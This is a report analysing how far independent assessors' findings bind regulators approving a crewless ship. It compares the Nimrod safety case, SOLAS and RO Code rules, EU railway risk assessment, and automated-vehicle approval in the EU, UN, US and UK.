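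A shortage of assessors can help keep them independent. If only one firm can assess the *Petrel*'s software, the supplier can't easily replace the firm after an unwelcome finding. The firm then has less to fear from refusing to approve the software, although it may also have less reason to work carefully.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British military aircraft shows how an assessor from a separate company can still fail. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire broke out where the crew couldn't reach it and there was no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, *Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the inquiry, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

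The report's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to design flaws. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor added to the duct system in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refueling equipment in about 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on the duct.

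The Nimrod aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, by then the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft completed the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the team's independent adviser and was supposed to check that BAE had classified the risks properly and included evidence of how it would reduce them.

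BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was among those it had not properly assessed. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. It had never clarified its role, and the representative it had sent to the critical meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. The ministry's team also approved the work and later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable".

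QinetiQ would probably have passed several usual tests of independence. It was a separate company from BAE, the summary attributes none of the design flaws to it, and its client was the ministry rather than the manufacturer. But the ministry was also responsible for part of the safety case, so QinetiQ was advising a team whose work it might have to criticize.

Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He also said that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. The summary contains no claim that QinetiQ approved the work to protect its fees, so the Nimrod case is poor evidence that payment biases findings. It does show that removing an assessor's ties to the manufacturer doesn't ensure that the assessor assesses the work properly.

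The ministry's team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. A clearer mandate or a rule on what an assessor's report must contain might have helped. EU railway assessors have to set out their assessment plan, the scope and limits of their work, and what they did in detail. Under such a rule, QinetiQ could not have left the reports unread without either disclosing it or lying.

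Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports the two companies' brief first responses. BAE said that nobody will ever finally determine the cause, while QinetiQ said it needed time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so only the most probable physical cause could be identified, although British and American investigators confirmed the main conclusions. The findings about how QinetiQ did its work don't depend on which pipe leaked.

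After this failure of independent checking, Haddon-Cave made independence one of four principles for reform, along with leadership, people and simplicity. He recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, because he had concluded that its team had "outsourced its thinking". He also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them more focused. He wanted to repair the relationships between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, and to put an independent Military Airworthiness Authority in charge of regulation. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, his statement on the ministry's response (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

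The new authority opened in April 2010. Its auditors check whether the armed services follow its rules, and engineers can contact it without going through their own chain of command. But it was less independent than Haddon-Cave had proposed. He wanted it to have a ring-fenced budget and staff, and the government agreed only in principle, so the authority had to seek money through the ministry's usual planning process. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that by 2012 the authority had never reached its full number of staff. Haddon-Cave also wanted its premises to be entirely separate from the organizations that buy and operate aircraft, but most of its staff went to Abbey Wood in Bristol, where the ministry's equipment-buying organization has its headquarters.

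## Do an assessor's findings bind the flag state?

An assessor's findings don't strictly bind the flag state, although some are much harder to set aside than others. The main shipping treaties leave the decision about a ship to its flag state, and an assessor has only the power that the flag state has delegated to it or that the owner has accepted in a contract. Even a fully independent assessor can't keep the *Petrel* in port unless the law gives its finding some effect.

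### Where the flag state's power comes from

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag, including their construction, equipment and seaworthiness. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards. The article does not require the state to follow the surveyor's advice, but it does require the state to conform to generally accepted international regulations, such as SOLAS. In a resolution on the audits of its member states, IMO (2025) reaffirmed that the flag state is primarily responsible for controlling its ships.

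SOLAS regulation I/6 allows the flag state to delegate ship surveys to a recognized organization (RO). The regulation's current wording comes from IMO's *Protocol of 1988 relating to the International Convention* (1988), which took effect in 2000. A flag state that uses an RO must at least empower it to require repairs and to inspect a ship when a port state asks. But the flag state must still "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the work, and under regulation I/12 it assumes full responsibility for every certificate, whoever signed it. The guarantee is a strong argument against treating an RO's finding as final, because a state could hardly guarantee surveys that it had no power to correct.

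Regulation XI-1/1 requires flag states to follow the RO Code when they delegate to recognized organizations (ROs). The Code requires the flag state to specify what each RO may do, such as approving drawings or issuing certificates, and for which types of ship. The flag state must also send IMO a list of its ROs and the conditions of their authority, for circulation to other governments.

The flag state and the RO then put the details in a written agreement, for which IMO provides a model. The Marshall Islands, Russia and IACS proposed a revised version in IMO's *Draft revised model agreement for the authorization of recognized organizations* (2019). Under this draft, the flag state's Administration accepts the RO's certificates as its own as long as the RO complies with the RO Code. But interpretations of the rules, exemptions and equivalent solutions remain "the prerogative of the Administration".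 Actual agreements may differ, since the model is voluntary.

That reservation matters a great deal for a crewless ship. A conventional ship mostly follows existing rules, so an RO can survey and certify it with few decisions from the flag state. But each of the *Petrel*'s departures from the rules needs an exemption or an equivalent solution. An RO could survey the *Petrel* and sign its certificate, but only after the flag state had decided what counts as safe enough.

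### Three kinds of finding

A single classification society could class the *Petrel*, issue its statutory certificate and verify its navigation software, but these three findings have different legal effects.

| Finding | Source of the assessor's power | Force against the flag state |
|---|---|---|
| Class decision | Contract with the owner or shipyard | Mostly advisory, but close to presumptive for structure, machinery and electrical systems |
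| Statutory certificate issued by an RO | Delegation by the flag state | Delegated |
| Third-party verification report | None under the treaties; a contract or the flag state's own rules set its role | Advisory, unless national rules give it more weight |

The flag state can't order a classification society to class a ship, but SOLAS regulation II-1/3-1 requires the ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a society the flag state recognizes, or national standards that are equally safe. In a text on port inspections, the Council of the European Union defined a classification certificate as a document confirming compliance with that regulation. A society's refusal under a private contract can therefore leave a ship without something public law requires. To approve the ship anyway, the flag state would need another recognized society to accept it, or equally safe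 standards of its own.

Some flag states have no standards of their own to use in place of a classification society's rules. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates British ships, listed six authorized societies in a December 2020 notice, *Ship Inspection and Survey Organisations*. At that time the UK used no rules of its own that it considered equivalent to the societies' rules, though it reserved the right to do so. The agency could accept an alternative standard for a novel feature, but the notice provides for an authorized society to propose it. If all six had refused to class a ship because of its machinery, the agency would have had to develop its own standards before it could approve the ship.

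But Regulation II-1/3-1 does not mention navigation. If a classification society declined to class the *Petrel* only because it turns too late near fishing boats, the flag state might still be free to approve it.

The Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* tells port inspectors to distinguish carefully between an RO that issues statutory certificates and a classification society that issues its own. A third-party verification report is neither kind of certificate. Norway gives the report more weight by requiring confirmation of equivalent safety in the application, but that requirement comes from Norwegian rules rather than SOLAS.

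### The assessor refuses and the flag state wants to approve

The flag state can approve the *Petrel* over its verifier's objection, but if an RO objected and withheld the certificate, the flag state would need another survey. Regulation I/12 provides for issuing a certificate after a survey to a ship that complies with the rules, so an official could not properly sign one just to override the RO. The flag state could survey the ship with its own officers or authorize another RO to do it. Under regulation I/13, it could also ask another government to survey the ship and issue the certificate, which would have the same force as its own.

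Whether the flag state could order the RO to sign depends on what they disagree about. Suppose the RO thinks passing 200 meters from a fishing boat is too close. That is a dispute about the standard, and the flag state decides how to interpret the rules and what counts as equivalent. The RO Code lets an RO accept something that falls short of a requirement "under the terms determined by the flag State", including by exemption. The RO would then have to assess the *Petrel* against the flag state's figure, even if it preferred a stricter one.

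Suppose the flag state has set the limit at 200 meters and the ship came within 120 meters in a trial. The flag state's power to interpret rules does not let it change that measurement. The RO Code's rule against outside influence on results also has no exception for governments, so an RO pressured to record 200 meters would have good grounds to refuse.

The doubt about the *Petrel* is mostly a dispute about the standard. A flag state can therefore overrule it more easily than an objection about a failed test, although the doubt may be just as serious.

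Overruling an RO does carry a risk for the flag state. Under the Paris MoU's criteria, port inspectors can hold an RO responsible for a fault that leads to a detention only if the RO carried out the latest survey for the certificate. If the Administration surveyed the *Petrel* itself after an RO had refused, and a port state later detained the ship for the same fault, the detention would count against the flag but not the RO. A flag state with few software engineers of its own would have reason to hesitate before overruling an RO.

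Other governments have few ways to challenge the approval. Under Article 94, a state with clear grounds to believe that a flag state is not properly controlling a ship may report the facts to it. The flag state must then investigate and, if appropriate, correct the problem, but this leaves the investigation to the government that approved the ship. The IMO also audits its member states, but those audits examine how a state implements the treaties in general.

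### The assessor approves and the flag state refuses

A favorable verification report doesn't entitle the *Petrel*'s owner to a certificate, and class doesn't either. A ship could be fully in class and still lack the flag state's permission to trade.

An RO's approval is more awkward for the flag state, because an RO with a general authorization may issue a certificate before the Administration has looked at the ship. The Administration may also have agreed to accept that certificate as its own. If it disagrees with the approval, it needs a way to withdraw the certificate, and the RO Code lists withdrawal among the matters to consider when setting an RO's authority. IMO also recommends that flag states carry out supplementary surveys to check ships' compliance themselves.

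For a ship like the *Petrel*, the dispute should arise before anyone signs. In the UK, the MCA must approve the first issue of every exemption certificate. The 2019 draft agreement also requires the Administration's approval before an RO issues an exemption or accepts an equivalent. Under the MASS Code, the Administration must agree to the criteria for judging the ship, so it can withhold agreement long before an RO reaches a favorable conclusion.

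Under SOLAS regulation I/12, the main cargo ship certificates "shall be issued" after a survey to a ship that complies. An owner whose lifeboats meet every measurable requirement could make a good case from that wording that the flag state must issue the certificate. That case is harder to make for a crewless ship, because its compliance depends on criteria that the Administration has to accept. SOLAS chapter I has no procedure for appealing to IMO against a refusal, so the owner would have to use whatever appeal the flag state's national law allows, or register the ship elsewhere.

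If the *Petrel*'s first flag state refused to certify it and the ship changed flag, the new flag state could certify it without learning why the first had refused. Under regulation I/14, when a ship moves between two SOLAS states, the old flag state must send the new one copies of the ship's certificates and any available survey reports, but only if the new one asks within three months. The *Petrel* would have no certificate to copy, and a verifier's report might not count as a survey report.

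### An RO finds a ship in service unfit

An RO's most immediate power is over a ship that already has a certificate. Under regulation I/6, if the ship no longer corresponds substantially with its certificate, or can't go to sea without danger to itself or to persons on board, the RO must immediately ensure corrective action and notify the Administration in due course. If nobody corrects the fault, the ship should lose the relevant certificate, and the RO must notify the Administration immediately. If the ship is in a foreign port, the port state must also be notified immediately and, where applicable, must keep the ship from sailing until it can sail safely.

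The RO's finding can therefore stop a ship before the flag state has considered the matter. The flag state could still disagree, but by then a foreign government would have received a warning. This is the closest a maritime assessor comes to making a binding decision.

The flag state has some control over the procedure. Under the RO Code, it must give ROs specific instructions on what to do about an unfit ship, and the ROs must follow them. For example, it could require a surveyor to telephone the Administration before withdrawing a certificate. But the RO would still have a duty under SOLAS to ensure corrective action immediately.

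The rule's wording suits crewless ships poorly. Suppose a surveyor finds that a software update has made the *Petrel* turn 30 seconds later near fishing boats. The *Petrel* has nobody on board, and a collision that killed the crew of a small wooden boat might hardly damage it. Regulation I/6 mentions danger to the ship and to people on board, and the RO Code adds unreasonable threats to the marine environment, but neither mentions people on other vessels in this context.

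The surveyor could argue that any collision endangers the ship. A better argument may be that the updated ship no longer corresponds with its certificate, though the MASS certificate's record has no field for the software version. The surveyor could also cite regulation I/11, which prohibits changes to equipment covered by a survey, once the survey is complete, without the Administration's approval. Surveys of cargo ships cover navigational equipment. However, IMO wrote the regulation with physical equipment in mind and did not mention software, so the company could dispute that it applies.

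The control center ashore has its own certificate. If that certificate lapses or is withdrawn, the MASS Code recommends that the Administration review the effect on the ship's certificate. A finding against the center therefore does not automatically cancel the *Petrel*'s certificate, even though the ship depends on the master who works there.

### A dispute over what ROs must report

A flag state can respond only to problems it hears about, and governments and classification societies have disagreed about how much ROs should report. One clause in the draft model agreement would have required an RO to tell the flag state as soon as possible about any dangerous occurrences, accidents, breakdowns or failures it knew of on a ship. In 2019, the Marshall Islands, Russia and IACS proposed deleting the clause. They considered it unrealistic to report "any failures" and pointed out that other clauses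 already covered faults serious enough to detain a ship.

The non-mandatory part of the RO Code already contained similar wording. Norway and other sponsors later proposed deleting or amending the clause. The argument was still going on in 2022, when Austria, Belgium and other governments proposed changes to align the clause with the RO Code (IMO, *Proposal on paragraph 6.5.5 of the draft model agreement*).

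The societies' objection is reasonable for conventional ships, where reports of every failed pump and broken light would make the few that matter hard to find. But for a new technology with hardly any accidents, minor failures make up much of the available evidence. If the *Petrel*'s radar lost a fishing boat for ten seconds, no surveyor would detain the ship, but twenty such reports from several ships with the same software might lead the flag state to reconsider the approval. A narrower clause could require reports only of failures in autonomous functions.

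### The owner moves to another RO

The strictest rule on an assessor's findings protects them when a shipowner changes assessors. When an owner moves a ship's certification to a new RO, section 3.9.3 of part 2 of the RO Code requires the old one to provide access to the ship's history file without undue delay. The file includes overdue surveys, overdue conditions of class, and any operating conditions or restrictions. A condition of class is a requirement the classification society attaches to the ship's class, such as repairing a cracked plate by a certain date.

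The new RO must not issue certificates until the ship has passed all overdue surveys and met all overdue conditions "as specified by the losing organization", so it can't decide that the old RO was too strict about the cracked plate. Within a month of issuing the certificates, it must also tell the old RO when, where and how the owner dealt with each overdue item.

This rule would stop an owner from escaping a repair by changing ROs, but only if the repair is already overdue. Suppose the old RO told the *Petrel*'s owner on March 1 to correct the late turns by June 30. If the owner transfers the ship to a new RO in May, the condition is not yet overdue, and the rule doesn't prevent the new RO from issuing certificates. The new RO might still learn of the condition from the technical documents in the file and impose it again, but it could also decide for itself whether the condition is needed.

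A second safeguard covers ships that have lost their class or are changing it for safety reasons. Before issuing a statutory certificate to such a ship, an RO must give the flag state a reasonable time to say whether a full inspection is necessary. The Code does not specify who determines the reason for a change. An owner who wants a more lenient society can say that the new one offered a better price, and unless the old society contradicts this, the flag state may have no reason to look further. ROs must also agree on special precautions for transfers of older ships, from at least the age of 15, and of ships from organizations that the flag state doesn't recognize. A crewless ship is likely to be new, so the precautions for older ships would not apply to it.

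The transfer rules also don't help much when an assessor objects before a ship has its first certificate, because they apply to "transfer of the certification" from one RO to another, and a ship that an RO has refused to certify has no certification to transfer. The rules don't cover the *Petrel*'s verifier either, so the owner could replace it without giving its simulations to the next firm.

The flag state might also notice a change of RO from the ROs' own reports. Under the 2019 draft agreement, an RO must tell the Administration immediately when it is asked to class a ship that is joining the register. If two ROs reported requests for the same ship, an official who compared the reports could ask the first RO what had happened. A change of verifier would not produce either report.

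Even the rule on overdue conditions binds only the new RO. The Administration could still survey the ship and issue the certificate itself, though it would then have to guarantee a ship with a known, unresolved fault.

### Complaints and appeals

An owner who disagrees with an RO can also ask it to reconsider. The RO Code requires each RO to have a documented process for complaints (section 5.11) and for appeals (section 5.12), and the appeals process must follow the flag state's requirements. The Code sets no deadline, does not require anyone outside the RO to hear the appeal, and does not specify whether a disputed decision takes effect in the meantime. The same RO may therefore handle appeals differently for two flag states.

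The sponsors of the 2019 draft agreement proposed deleting a section headed "Rules for administrative proceedings", partly because they too found it unclear what the section should contain. They offered a replacement that repeated the RO Code's sentence on appeals, in case other governments wanted to keep the section.

The fishermen's position is weaker than the owner's. Under the RO Code, anyone with a justified interest in a ship's certification is an interested party and has a part in developing an RO's rules. But the sentence on complaints doesn't mention interested parties, and the RO need not suspend a certificate while it considers the fishermen's complaint. The complaint might have some effect later, since an RO must consider past complaints when it plans its internal audits.

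Neither process helps an assessor whose warning the flag state has ignored. The draft agreement provides for arbitration or court proceedings between the Administration and the RO, but only for disputes connected with the agreement. An RO might use that clause if officials ordered it to falsify a survey. Its claim would be much weaker if the Administration had lawfully exercised its own judgment and approved the ship.

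Ending the agreement is also too slow to settle an argument about one ship. Under the draft, either side can terminate on 12 months' notice, and at two crossings a day the *Petrel* would make about 730 in that time. Either side can terminate sooner if the other commits a breach and doesn't remedy it in time, but an honest disagreement about safety may not be a breach.

### What EU law adds

When EU member states delegate, Directive 2009/15 also requires a formal written agreement, or an equivalent legal arrangement, that sets out each organization's specific duties. The directive instructs governments to draw on IMO's earlier model agreement. European Union (2020) therefore treated IMO's revised model as capable of "decisively influencing" EU law, even though IMO offers it only as guidance. As a result, the dispute over reporting minor failures matters more for EU flag states than the model's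 voluntary status suggests.

Under Regulation 391/2009, an organization also needs EU recognition before a member state can authorize it, and the European Commission can fine the organization or withdraw that recognition. A member state therefore can't resolve a disagreement by delegating to an unrecognized society that is willing to sign. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU but gave these powers to its own government. The recognition criteria, as the MCA reproduces them, bar an organization from doing class or statutory work for an owner with whom it has "business, personal or family links". This ban can't sensibly include the survey contract itself, even though that is a business link. The RO Code has no such explicit rule.

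The flag state can use these powers to punish an organization for poor performance, but not to settle a disagreement over an individual ship. Under the British procedure, the agency first sends a written notice and holds discussions. If the problem persists, it goes to the organization's senior management, which gets at least six weeks to answer formal objections. The organization can also ask for an oral hearing before it loses recognition. This is fair to an organization whose business is at stake, but the *Petrel* could make 84 crossings in those six weeks, so the flag state would have to deal with the ship separately.

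### What a port state may do

The neighboring country can inspect the *Petrel* when it arrives, but it can't redo the whole assessment. Under SOLAS regulation I/19, port officers must accept a valid certificate unless they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment doesn't correspond substantially with the certificate, or that the owner has failed to maintain the ship or equipment or has changed either without permission.

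If officers have clear grounds, IMO's *Port State Control* calls for a more detailed inspection. It also counts a master or crew not knowing essential shipboard procedures as clear grounds. If the officers confirm the problem, they must keep the ship in port until it can sail without danger to the ship or people on board. They must inform the flag state's consul or diplomats in writing and notify the RO that issued the certificate. If they can't detain the ship, or have allowed it to sail on, they must warn the authorities at its next port.

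SOLAS entitles a ship to compensation if a port state unduly detains or delays it. This rule protects owners from arbitrary inspections, but it also gives an officer a reason to let the *Petrel* go when the evidence is unclear.

Port state officers who obtain the assessor's report on the late turns might have clear grounds if the company hid those results from the flag state, or if the supplier changed the software without permission. But if the flag state read the report and approved the ship anyway, the *Petrel* may correspond exactly with its certificate. The port state would then be disagreeing with the flag state's standard, and regulation I/19 gives officers little basis for detaining a ship for that reason.

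The officers would also find it hard to check the software. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), an alert from a large ship register, warns that the latest procedures "significantly reduce tolerance for 'paper compliance'". Officers can test a fire pump to see whether it works as the certificate implies, but they can't test how the software behaves in traffic. They might also want to test the master's knowledge, but the master is in a control center that may be in another country. The Paris MoU's examples of faults for which an RO may be responsible include corrosion, cracks and defective cargo hatches, but not software.

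However, regulation I/19 may protect the *Petrel* less than it protects a conventional ship. It covers certificates issued under SOLAS regulations I/12 and I/13, while the MASS Safety Certificate is an additional certificate issued under a voluntary code. On a literal reading, the port state must accept the ship's SOLAS certificates, including one recording an exemption, but has no duty under regulation I/19 to accept the MASS certificate. The flag state could reply that the exemption depends on the MASS approval, so rejecting the approval would amount to rejecting the exemption.

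The port state's strongest power is over entry. Under the law of the sea, it can set conditions for ships that call at its ports and take steps to prevent them from breaking those conditions. It has less power over ships that only pass through its territorial sea, where it can't apply its own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment unless they give effect to generally accepted international ones. The power over entry would give the neighbor a legal basis for requiring a satisfactory report from its own assessor before the *Petrel* enters port. The ship could then trade on the route only with that report, even though the report wouldn't legally bind the flag state.

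## How binding are findings on railways, on roads and in the air?

A flag state can approve the *Petrel* over its verifier's objection without giving a reason. A railway safety authority in the EU cannot set aside the result of an assessment so easily. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' own employees make many findings on the regulator's behalf, and carmakers can often put driverless vehicles on the road without a regulator's approval.

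### Railways: a presumption in the company's favor

Suppose a railway company wants to replace the drivers on one of its lines with an automated system. Under Regulation 402/2013, it must appoint an assessor if the change is significant. The criteria include the worst credible result of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor or reverse it. The company must also count recent smaller changes to the same system, so it can't avoid an assessment by dividing the project into minor steps. A driverless line would almost certainly qualify as a significant change.

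The company decides "if and how" to take the assessor's conclusions into account before it gives the change what the European Commission calls "safety acceptance" and signs its declaration that the risks are under control. Jovicic thinks the company should not normally need to reject a conclusion, because the assessor should report problems early enough for the company to fix them. If the company rejects one, it must document its reasons and monitor whether its own measures work in practice. The assessor's final report must list every point still in dispute.

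Many significant changes don't need official authorization. For those, the company's acceptance is the last decision before the change goes ahead, so the assessor's finding is only advice to the company paying for it. The national safety authority supervises how companies apply the regulation, but it doesn't approve these changes.

If the change does need authorization, as a new type of train would, the assessment restricts the authority. Article 15 requires the authority to accept the company's declaration when deciding whether to authorize the train. The authority may not request additional checks or risk analyses unless it can "demonstrate the existence of a substantial safety risk".

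The authority must accept the company's declaration, which is separate from the assessor's report. Read literally, the rule therefore protects even a company that overruled its assessor, as long as the company documented its reasons. The authority could respond by citing the assessor's objection as evidence of a substantial risk, but the regulation doesn't define "substantial", so it isn't clear how much evidence would be enough. The assessor's detailed log of problems might help, but according to Jovicic the authority can see it only with the company's permission.

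The rule works poorly when nobody has looked for a danger. If the same rule applied to the *Petrel*'s flag state, the state could point to the simulations in which avoiding one fishing boat brought the ship close to another. If the assessor had never run those simulations, the flag state would have had little evidence of the risk, and it could not have required anyone to run them until it had demonstrated that risk.

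Private notified bodies, which check trains and equipment against the EU's technical specifications, may have more room to object to a company's declaration than the public authority does, even though the company appoints them too. Where a specification itself requires a risk assessment, the notified body must accept the declaration unless it "justifies and documents its doubts" about the assumptions or results. Documenting a doubt is much easier than demonstrating a substantial risk, which is the standard the authority must meet.

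The EU adopted these rules largely to open the railway market. Jovicic describes how separate national rules used to lead to repeated and often unnecessary checks whenever trains crossed a border. Limiting what an authority may ask for prevents this, but it also makes the authority depend on the quality of assessors it did not choose. An authority that discovers poor work can complain to the body that accredited the assessor. The assessor could then lose its accreditation, but the complaint does not cancel the report.

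The European Commission's consolidated text lists one amendment, from 2015, which left the articles on assessment reports unchanged but added some figures for assessors to use. For example, a failure is "highly improbable" if it occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous running. This is a design target for technical systems whose failure could lead directly to an accident with several deaths.

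A presumption is easier to defend when an assessor has checked the system against a numerical target like that. But the target applies only to failures, and the *Petrel*'s software could turn too late near fishing boats while working as its supplier intended.

Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU and may soon change it. *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, includes an April 2026 note about a further review planned for towards the end of the year, after the release of an updated regulation.

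### Automated vehicles that need approval

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. An approval authority examines the type, and its approval covers every vehicle of that type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for driverless vehicles. The approval authorities "or their technical services" assess whether a system meets them. A technical service is a testing organization that the authority designates and the manufacturer normally pays.

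The manufacturer submits a description of the system and its operating conditions, a safety concept, the results of the manufacturer's own tests, and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The technical service examines this evidence, carries out tests and reports to the authority, which grants or refuses approval. The report is legally advisory. But the regulation allows the authority to leave the whole assessment to the technical service, and an authority with few software engineers may have no basis for disagreeing with the findings.

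The assessor of a driverless car has more to compare it with than the *Petrel*'s assessor does. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. This is more specific than the safety of "a conventional ship", and it explicitly includes people outside the vehicle. The regulation also defines some measurements, such as time to collision. When one vehicle is directly behind another, this is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds, so a car 40 meters behind a truck and closing at 10 meters per second has 4 seconds.

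The approved software also has an identification number, which covers the parts that matter for the approval. If the manufacturer changed how the vehicle avoids collisions, an inspector could compare the number in the vehicle with the one in the approval documents.

Type approval alone doesn't entitle a company to run driverless vehicles wherever it likes, because member states can still regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. The EU also capped registrations, which limited how many vehicles could be on the road if an approval turned out to be a mistake. The cap was 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to draft recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment lifted the cap for vehicles that park themselves in designated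 facilities, and that it took effect on March 24, 2026. Parking is a sensible place to start because it is slow and takes place in a known area.

Governments also agreed on wider rules in June 2026, when the UN's forum on vehicle regulations voted for a regulation on automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafters relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Much therefore depends on the assessor's judgment, as it does with ships.

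The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30, 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, or at least 13, object by the end of January 2027. That many objections are unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favor, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

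Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. A single authority's decision to accept a technical service's report could therefore let a manufacturer sell in dozens of countries. This saves manufacturers from repeating the assessment, but it also gives them a reason to apply where the authority and its technical services are easiest to satisfy, as shipowners may do when choosing a flag. A country that doubts the new rules can object or decline to apply them from the start, but unlike a port state dealing with a crewless ship, it must decide before it has seen any particular vehicle.

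The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement. That agreement does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals, so an approval in Germany or Japan would not bind American regulators.

### American vehicles and the AV STEP proposal

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior approval from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can investigate later and require a recall. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how well software must drive. A robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard without any outsider having judged its driving, though some states require their own permits. Transport Topics reported in 2026 that Waymo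 was carrying customers in 11 cities with a fleet of thousands.

A manufacturer needs NHTSA's permission only if the vehicle does not meet a standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. The manufacturer can then apply for an exemption.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would have reported on their operations and could have obtained exemptions. Each application would have had to include an assessment by an independent third party (NHTSA, 2025). The assessor would have examined how far the vehicle conformed to industry standards, whether evidence supported the safety case, and how the company managed safety. The review of the safety case had to cover whether the company had considered the variety of situations that could lead to a crash, and whether its simulation tools were representative and accurate. The *Petrel*'s assessor has doubts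 about the range of situations considered and would need to check the simulation tools.

NHTSA described the assessments as "informative but not determinative". A favorable report would not have guaranteed admission, and the agency would have weighed an unfavorable one with the rest of the application. The finding would therefore have been advisory, as it is for the *Petrel*, but NHTSA would have known much more about how the assessor reached it.

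The assessor had to list its concerns and recommendations, describe the conditions under which its conclusions held, and disclose any documents or data the company had refused to provide. The company had to explain what it had done about each recommendation. NHTSA could talk to the assessor without the company's consent. If the *Petrel*'s flag state had the same rules, it would be hard to leave the late turns in the assessor's report out of the application.

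The company also had to disclose any other independent assessment it had started on the same subjects. NHTSA wanted to know whether a company had replaced an unfavorable report or ended an assessment early to avoid one. It recognized that companies sometimes have good reasons to change assessors, so an earlier assessment would not have disqualified a later one. The ship rules don't require this disclosure when an owner replaces a verifier.

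Three kinds of conflict would have disqualified an assessment. An interested party could not own or control the assessor, which excluded companies' internal auditors. The assessor could not hold a financial interest in such a party, apart from trivial or well-diversified holdings. The fee could not depend on the outcome or on whether the company submitted the application containing the report. If the assessor had helped design the product, the company only had to disclose this, and NHTSA would decide how much it affected the assessment's credibility.

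NHTSA's proposal let the applicant choose the assessor and did not list the hope of future work as a disqualifying conflict. A firm that earned most of its income from one robotaxi company could have assessed that company for a fixed fee. NHTSA said that its list might not be exhaustive and that it would consider other signs of a conflict, so it could have given such a report less weight. But the proposal did not expressly require the assessor to disclose what share of its income came from the applicant, so NHTSA might not have known about the dependence.

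The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most carmakers, doubted that independent entities could do the assessments and asked NHTSA to let manufacturers certify their own safety cases instead. It also wanted clear criteria for who could be an assessor and what evidence would be acceptable. This second request was reasonable, because NHTSA had not prescribed a format for safety cases or a list of standards, so two assessors might have expected quite different things. But self-certification would have removed the outside check that the proposal was meant to add.

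NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Its official summary cites the comments it received and progress on its other initiatives. According to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of driverless operations, but the comments suggested that few companies would join. Some of the concerns were about the independent assessor, which NHTSA considered essential. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had instead argued for a mandatory program.

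AV STEP was voluntary, so it was always going to have difficulty attracting companies whose vehicles already met the standards. They would have paid for an assessment and accepted extra reporting for little in return. A company that needed an exemption had more to gain, but it could apply for one outside the program. NHTSA is now writing guidance to speed up those exemptions, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

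NHTSA is also changing the standards. Crowell & Moring reports that in June 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles without manual controls. If it makes more such changes, fewer companies will need exemptions, and the agency will have fewer occasions to ask for an independent assessment.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorize a vehicle as self-driving if satisfied that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is legally responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives.

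The Act does not require an independent assessor or make any outside finding binding on the minister's decision. It leaves much of the procedure to regulations, which could add an assessor. Technical services may also examine the vehicle for type approval, which is a separate step. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

The Act does provide for independent inspectors, who investigate incidents to find out what caused them and how to reduce the risk, without assigning blame. Their findings could improve later authorizations, but they come too late to affect the first one.

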